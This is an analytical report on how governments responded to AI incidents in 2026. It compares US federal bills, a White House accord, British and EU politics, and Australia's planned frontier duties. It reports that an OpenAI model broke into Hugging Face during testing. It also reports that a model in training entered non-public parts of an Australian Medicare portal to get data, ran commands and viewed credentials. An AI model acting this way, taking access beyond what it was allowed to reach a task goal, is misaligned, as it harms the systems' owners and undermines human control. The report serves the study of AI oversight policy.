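Democrats replied that Congress had already waited too long. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compared AI to social media and foreign interference online, where he thought Congress had failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with reducing the deficit, because even the industry wanted it. That is too optimistic, because AI companies disagree about which rules they want, and some that welcome oversight in public have privately warned against burdensome versions of it.

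### The White House accord

On 15 September Johnson said he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. Two weeks later Trump and six technology chief executives signed the voluntary accord on internal and external auditors. The accord was close to what Johnson had been asking for, since he had said the companies could police themselves.

The accord required little new from some signatories, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators access to their models. The executives' proposals therefore probably shaped its content. The timing could also reflect public opinion, since the midterms were five weeks away and the accord let Trump respond to worried voters without supporting a law. There is no good way to separate these motives without records of the negotiations.

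The White House's Super Intelligence Force then set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December. The deadline makes the promise easier to check, since in January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. Illinois won't require outside audits until 2028, so the voluntary accord could bring in outside audits sooner than the strictest state law. But a company that ignored its auditor's findings would face no legal penalty under the accord.

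### How the federal bills compare

By early December the main proposals ranged from an emergency off switch to government approval of every new frontier model. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. (It isn't the same as a proposal with the same name that Senator Mark Warner had published in July.)

| Proposal | Who would check models | When the government could step in | Stronger state laws |
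|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody; companies would report incidents within 15 days | After an incident | Not addressed |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Private auditors, with licensed verifiers for the largest companies | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Overridden in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | When a model is dangerous | Kept |
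| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Before any release, through a license | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Before release or internal use, and in emergencies | Kept |

The Kill Switch Act would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A strict reading would exempt a new model, because it can't have earned anything in the year before its release. Regulators could fix this when they update the definitions, which the bill requires them to do within 90 days and every year afterwards. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the bill wouldn't affect open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves.

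The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 training calculations, but adds two higher tiers based on revenue and spending. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the tiers in the July version. Companies with over $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier with constant access to their records.

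The verifier's job would be harder than the auditor's, because a company could fail even if it had followed its own framework. The verifier would judge whether, with the company's safeguards in place, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Who could stop a model?

Companies would have controlled Kennedy's kill switch, but Lieu and Moran's bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a system. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, while the largest fine in any state frontier law is $3 million per violation.

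The July version of FRONTIER would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would have lasted up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could have renewed the final order only with a new finding of danger. The bill would also have made this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials might no longer have been able to use export controls as they did in June.

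Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three newest proposals. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities or how much it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months. If the president signed SAFE in July 2027, those provisions would start in January 2029, more than a year after the point when Coxon feared things could already be out of control.

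### Would the bills have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have covered the breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The government could argue that a test stops being structured once a model breaks into another company, since the bill defines one kind of test as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill still wouldn't cover a model that OpenAI hadn't offered to others.

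FRONTIER would have done better, because its July version counts loss of control as an incident that developers must report and covers models that a company uses only internally. But its halting power would have been harder to use, because its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the narrow one in California's SB 53. The Commerce Secretary would have had to argue that the model might soon do something far worse than it had done.

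Licensing under MONITOR wouldn't have helped much by itself, because OpenAI wasn't trying to release the model. SAFE would have required testing before internal use. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which Hugging Face could presumably have used to seek compensation. Two other bills, one from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy and one from Trahan, would also let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. The Kill Switch Act and the July version of FRONTIER relied on fines, which go to the government.

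This difference matters a lot for recursive self-improvement, the danger that worries many insiders most. A company could automate its research with a model it never sells, and a law that applies only to products would not cover that model.

### Other proposals

Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. This would keep a slow review from blocking a release indefinitely, but an understaffed agency might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

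Some Democrats wanted to go much further. Khanna planned a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a series of safeguards was in place. Pramila Jayapal of Washington proposed requiring any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that this was a framework rather than an introduced bill and didn't define "AI company".

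### What changed after the election

The clearest change was in how federal bills treated state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. It was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, criticized this provision and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a new outline that would override only weaker state laws. She also planned disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement.

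Obernolte had not signed on to the revised version by 4 December. Before the election, Trahan needed a Republican partner because Republicans decided which bills reached the House floor, but they will lose that control in January. She therefore had less reason to accept the override of state laws that Obernolte's support had depended on. Hashim and his co-authors note that none of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. The election seems the best explanation for this, though it mostly gave power to people who already disliked preemption. Senator Maria Cantwell, for example, had opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard well before the election.

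House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, making him their fourth-ranking leader. He wanted Congress to pass his bill before the session ended on 3 January, but it was still in committee on 26 November. Bills introduced in November and December had even less time, so their sponsors were mostly setting out positions for the next Congress.

Democrats also disagreed about how to organize the work. A select committee could gather expertise that is now scattered across the House. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees if Obernolte and Trahan had filed it as one bill. One senior Democrat told Solender that the panel could learn about AI "for me", so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to. But leaders of those committees feared losing authority, and earlier AI working groups had produced road maps rather than laws. Jeffries, who is due to become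 speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee. In the Senate, Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House, but on 1 December he lost a leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hadn't taken a position.

Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Moran. A caucus can't approve bills or issue subpoenas, but its members plan to help write legislation and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. That could at least shorten delays like the weeks that passed between the Hugging Face disclosure and the first Senate inquiries.

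None of the frontier bills was close to enough votes to pass. If all 56 Democratic senators supported one, it would still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans, based on the 1 December count of 259 House Democrats. The SAFE draft had one Republican backer in Congress, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

Congress moved faster on data centers. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that includes protection for households against the electricity costs of data centers. Voters had complained about those costs in the election six days earlier. The bill wasn't yet law, but no frontier AI bill had got as far. Congress can apparently act on voters' concerns when they are widely shared and fairly specific, even with a divided government about to take office.

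### Which causes fit the dates?

Incidents and new capabilities explain where the main bills came from better than insider warnings do. The June draft followed the announcement of Mythos, and the July bills followed the June draft and a month of improvised federal action. The Hugging Face break-in came too late to have inspired the Kill Switch Act, but it explains the investigations and liability bills fairly well, because those deal with AI agents that hack other companies.

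The best evidence that the employees had influence is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop new models on their own. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the bill "responds directly" to "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement that more than 1,300 employees signed. The office could be exaggerating the connection to make the bill sound important, but the bill does address a subject the employees had written about. So far, though, it would only measure the pace of AI development, while the employees had asked for the means to slow it.

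Coxon had a much larger effect on attention than on legislation. The burst of statements began within a day of his posts, so soon that little else could explain it. His influence on the contents of any bill is harder to trace. He had called for companies to slow down together, and the SAFE draft would let officials slow them down, but by December senior executives had asked for much the same thing.

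Executives influenced the details of the proposed legislation. The day after Amodei called for independent evaluators in an essay, Adam Schiff wrote that independent monitors inside AI companies were "one of the most promising suggestions" and that legislation should require them of every company. In late November the SAFE draft's sponsors published an outline, and their text would put government evaluators inside the companies. Amodei probably didn't invent the idea, but Schiff repeated it within a day, and the bill's limits on growth in capabilities resemble Amodei's call for pacing. Schiff's own MONITOR Act relied instead on independent verification organizations.

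Of the causes of Washington's actions, the November scandal at [company] is the easiest to confuse with the others. [Chief executive] admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a data center company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. He told Congress in early December that he hadn't known of either allegation. Members of both parties attacked him at the hearings, and House leaders from both parties supported adding restrictions on chip exports to the annual defense bill.

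The scandal can explain the hearings on Nvidia and the push for export controls, but not why Trahan rewrote her bill or why Schiff wanted licenses for frontier models, since neither measure deals with smuggled chips. If Congress restricts chip sales before it passes anything on testing, it will probably be because of fear of China, which Johnson had used in September as a reason not to regulate AI.

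## Has the same happened outside the United States?

Australia's government responded to the events of 2026 with a plan to regulate frontier AI, but only after an OpenAI agent had broken into one of the government's websites. In Britain, polls show strong support for regulation, and more than 70 MPs and peers have asked for a ban on superintelligence, but the government has not introduced a bill. The European Union adopted its AI Act before the alarm began and postponed part of it in 2026.

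Levels of concern don't explain these differences well. In spring 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether AI made them more concerned than excited. About half of adults were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The share was lower in Britain, France and Germany, and was 16% in South Korea. The United States was among the most worried countries but had no federal law on frontier models, while the EU had a law covering them even though concern varied widely among its members. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed the ranking.

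### The United Kingdom

In January 2025 YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Of those polled, 87% wanted developers to have to prove their systems were safe before releasing them, and 60% would ban AI smarter than humans. ControlAI had an interest in high figures, and few people would object to proof of safety. But the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, research bodies that don't campaign for a ban, found in the same year that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it.

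ControlAI drafted the bill to ban superintelligence that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can make human authorities ineffective. A system would be hard to test against that definition before it was built, so the bill would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system.

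Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon resigned. The bill therefore can't have been a response to him. In February, Lord Hunt had already urged Britain to lead an international pause, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Coxon's resignation mainly gave the campaign publicity. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, called the outcry "a prime opportunity" to work towards an international ban in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

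Three days after Coxon's posts, the MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to back Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

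Two parliamentary committees also asked for legislation. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The committee's proposed prohibitions include developing superintelligence, but its report focuses on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Sobel also chairs this committee, so its report and his bill are not independent signs of pressure.

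The committee had also heard a case against new powers in February, when regulators told it that existing law largely covered discrimination by AI and that their main problem was a lack of money. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012. The argument is good for biased hiring software, which the commission can already pursue under the Equality Act, but poor for frontier models, because none of the regulators could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

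Insiders had a more visible influence on the Commons business committee, which reported in November. Former employees had described commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial reasons to keep quiet. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee listed weak whistleblower protection among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wanted a regulator that could pause risky training and block releases, and asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session.

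### Why support has not produced a British law

The UK government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill, and the following week's warnings did not change its position. The government said Sobel's bill was not the right approach and rejected the idea of a kill switch. Angela Rayner, the communities secretary, told LBC she was pleased companies were talking about the threats as well as the opportunities (*UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*).

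A British government with a majority can usually stop any bill it dislikes, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that Sobel's bill would go little further than its second reading, which the Commons had scheduled for 13 November. The campaign had persuaded many legislators, but not the ministers who control most of the Commons' time.

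Ministers also had little to fear from voters. Labour had promised AI legislation under the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, and had not delivered it, but the next general election isn't due until 2029. Since the letter had signatories in all the main parties, a voter who wanted a ban had no obvious party to switch to. Cross-party support makes a bill easier to pass once a government wants it, but it may also mean that a government loses fewer votes by doing nothing.

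Another obstacle is that American companies build most frontier models. A British ban could bind Google DeepMind's staff in London but not OpenAI's in San Francisco, so ministers can argue that only an international agreement would work. But Britain could act alone on some of what the committees asked for, such as requiring any company that sells a model there to report incidents, wherever it trained the model. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

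### The European Union

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so the warnings and break-ins of 2026 can't have led to it. The European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT made the original text look out of date. A popular product seems to have pushed these legislators to act, as campaigners elsewhere hoped a warning or an accident would.

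The Act's "high-risk" duties cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit and education. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to parts of the Act. That November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The resulting law, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review.

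Legislators had no obvious reason to delay based on public opinion. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84% of Europeans said AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, though more than 60% also viewed robots and AI at work positively. But people who want careful management may not know when a particular duty takes effect, and legislators can postpone a duty much more quietly than they can repeal it.

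Some politicians objected. In December 2025 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended that Ireland treat the Act as a minimum and not try to dilute it. According to Mondaq's *Oireachtas Joint Committee On Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*, the committee was responding to concerns that commercial interests might press for weaker rules. The committee also pointed to the EU's privacy law, which it thought had given companies clarity without driving investment away. A committee in a single member state had little chance of stopping a measure that the Commission supported.

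Insider warnings seem to have played little part in the delay. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in six days before the Omnibus took effect, and Coxon resigned six weeks after it did. Earlier warnings were mostly about frontier models. The duties covering those models had applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The delay is evidence that business interests can outweigh general public unease, but not that Europe dismissed catastrophic risk. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which suggests legislators would still act quickly on a specific harm.

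### Australia before the Medicare breach

In December 2025 Australia's Labor government dropped a plan for ten mandatory rules on AI (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). But in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory national standards, with legislation early in 2027. Large data centers would have to pay for their own grid connections and put as much energy into the grid as they used, and artists would control whether companies trained AI on their work.

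Albanese's speech included no duty to test models or report incidents, and he said he did not aim to legislate for every possible risk. Academics at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, read the plan as a softer alternative to the mandatory rules he had dropped. In *Television interview*, an ABC interviewer asked Albanese whether voters' angst had driven the change. He replied that AI was coming anyway and Australia had to shape it, which did not answer the question.

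Australians were already worried about AI before they knew about the Medicare breach. In a JWS Research survey that August, after the breach had happened, 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

### What the local incident changed

In June OpenAI gave a model in training a task that involved researching public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that when the model had trouble getting the data, it entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal, ran commands, looked at internal files and credentials, and saved files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

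OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, at a publicly available address. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) adds that the inbox was checked only once a day. Albanese made the breach public later that month and raised it at the United Nations.

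On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and had learned that it was better to share partial information. He also agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This was a strong argument for mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

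Politicians moved quickly after that. Six days after the hearing, the inquiry's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair wrote to Albanese recommending independent audits of frontier companies and prompt incident reports (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* describes the letter). On 10 November the government announced six duties for frontier companies and a new regulator to enforce them. The companies would have to:

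- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

All six reflect recommendations in the committee's letter, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company could commit by not taking reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Prosecutors might then not have to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in. The federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation into OpenAI under existing law.

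The government was the victim, Australians prize Medicare, and people could understand OpenAI's slow response without having any view about superintelligence. Those facts help explain the strong reaction, which direct damage can't, since Albanese himself called the direct implications minor. The weeks-long delay in reporting the hack also suggested a specific remedy, a reporting rule, whereas a forecast of extinction could support anything from an audit to a ban.

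The contrast between the July speech and the November plan is good evidence that the breach mattered, but other things happened in between. Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and American voters turned against data centers. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes Albanese saying that the US midterms reflected his July argument that AI companies need "social licence". He was also already preparing legislation, so he could add safety duties to an existing plan. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report recommends evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies' systems. This closely resembles Amodei's September proposal, so executives may have influenced the details even if the breach created the demand.

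The Australian government expects to introduce a bill in 2027 and hasn't settled which companies it would cover, how fast they must report or how large the penalties would be. The committee wants to stop regulators from using the information in mandatory reports to impose penalties, though regulators could still investigate independently. This would make companies more willing to report promptly, but could also make careless companies harder to punish.

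### What the three cases can show

| Place | Concern in Pew's 2025 survey | Main trigger | Party competition over AI safety | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Below the top group | Incidents and warnings from abroad | Little; a ban has backers in several parties | No government bill |
| European Union | About half in Italy and Greece, lower in France and Germany | ChatGPT's release, for the rules on general-purpose models | No single governing party for voters to punish | Law adopted in 2024; high-risk duties delayed in 2026 |
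| Australia | About half more concerned than excited | Breach of a government portal | Little; Labor and Liberal leaders of the inquiry agreed | Plan for mandatory duties; bill due in 2027 |

Britain and Australia are the most useful countries to compare. Both have parliamentary systems and centre-left governments that had set aside earlier plans for AI legislation. Both heard the same warnings from American insiders, and in both, politicians from rival parties wanted stronger rules. Only Australia's government is known to have discovered that an AI agent had been inside its systems, and only it proposed mandatory duties.

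But Australians were also more worried to begin with, and their government was already writing an AI bill. With only two countries to compare, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered most. The EU adds little to the comparison because it legislated two years earlier under different conditions. Party competition over AI safety was weak in all three places, so these cases can't show what effect fierce competition would have.

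The cases aren't independent either, because all three involve the same few companies, and a company that has accepted one government's reporting rule has less reason to fight another's. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents. If researchers knew which of these were government bodies, they could run a better test by checking whether those governments proposed rules sooner than others with similar levels of public concern.
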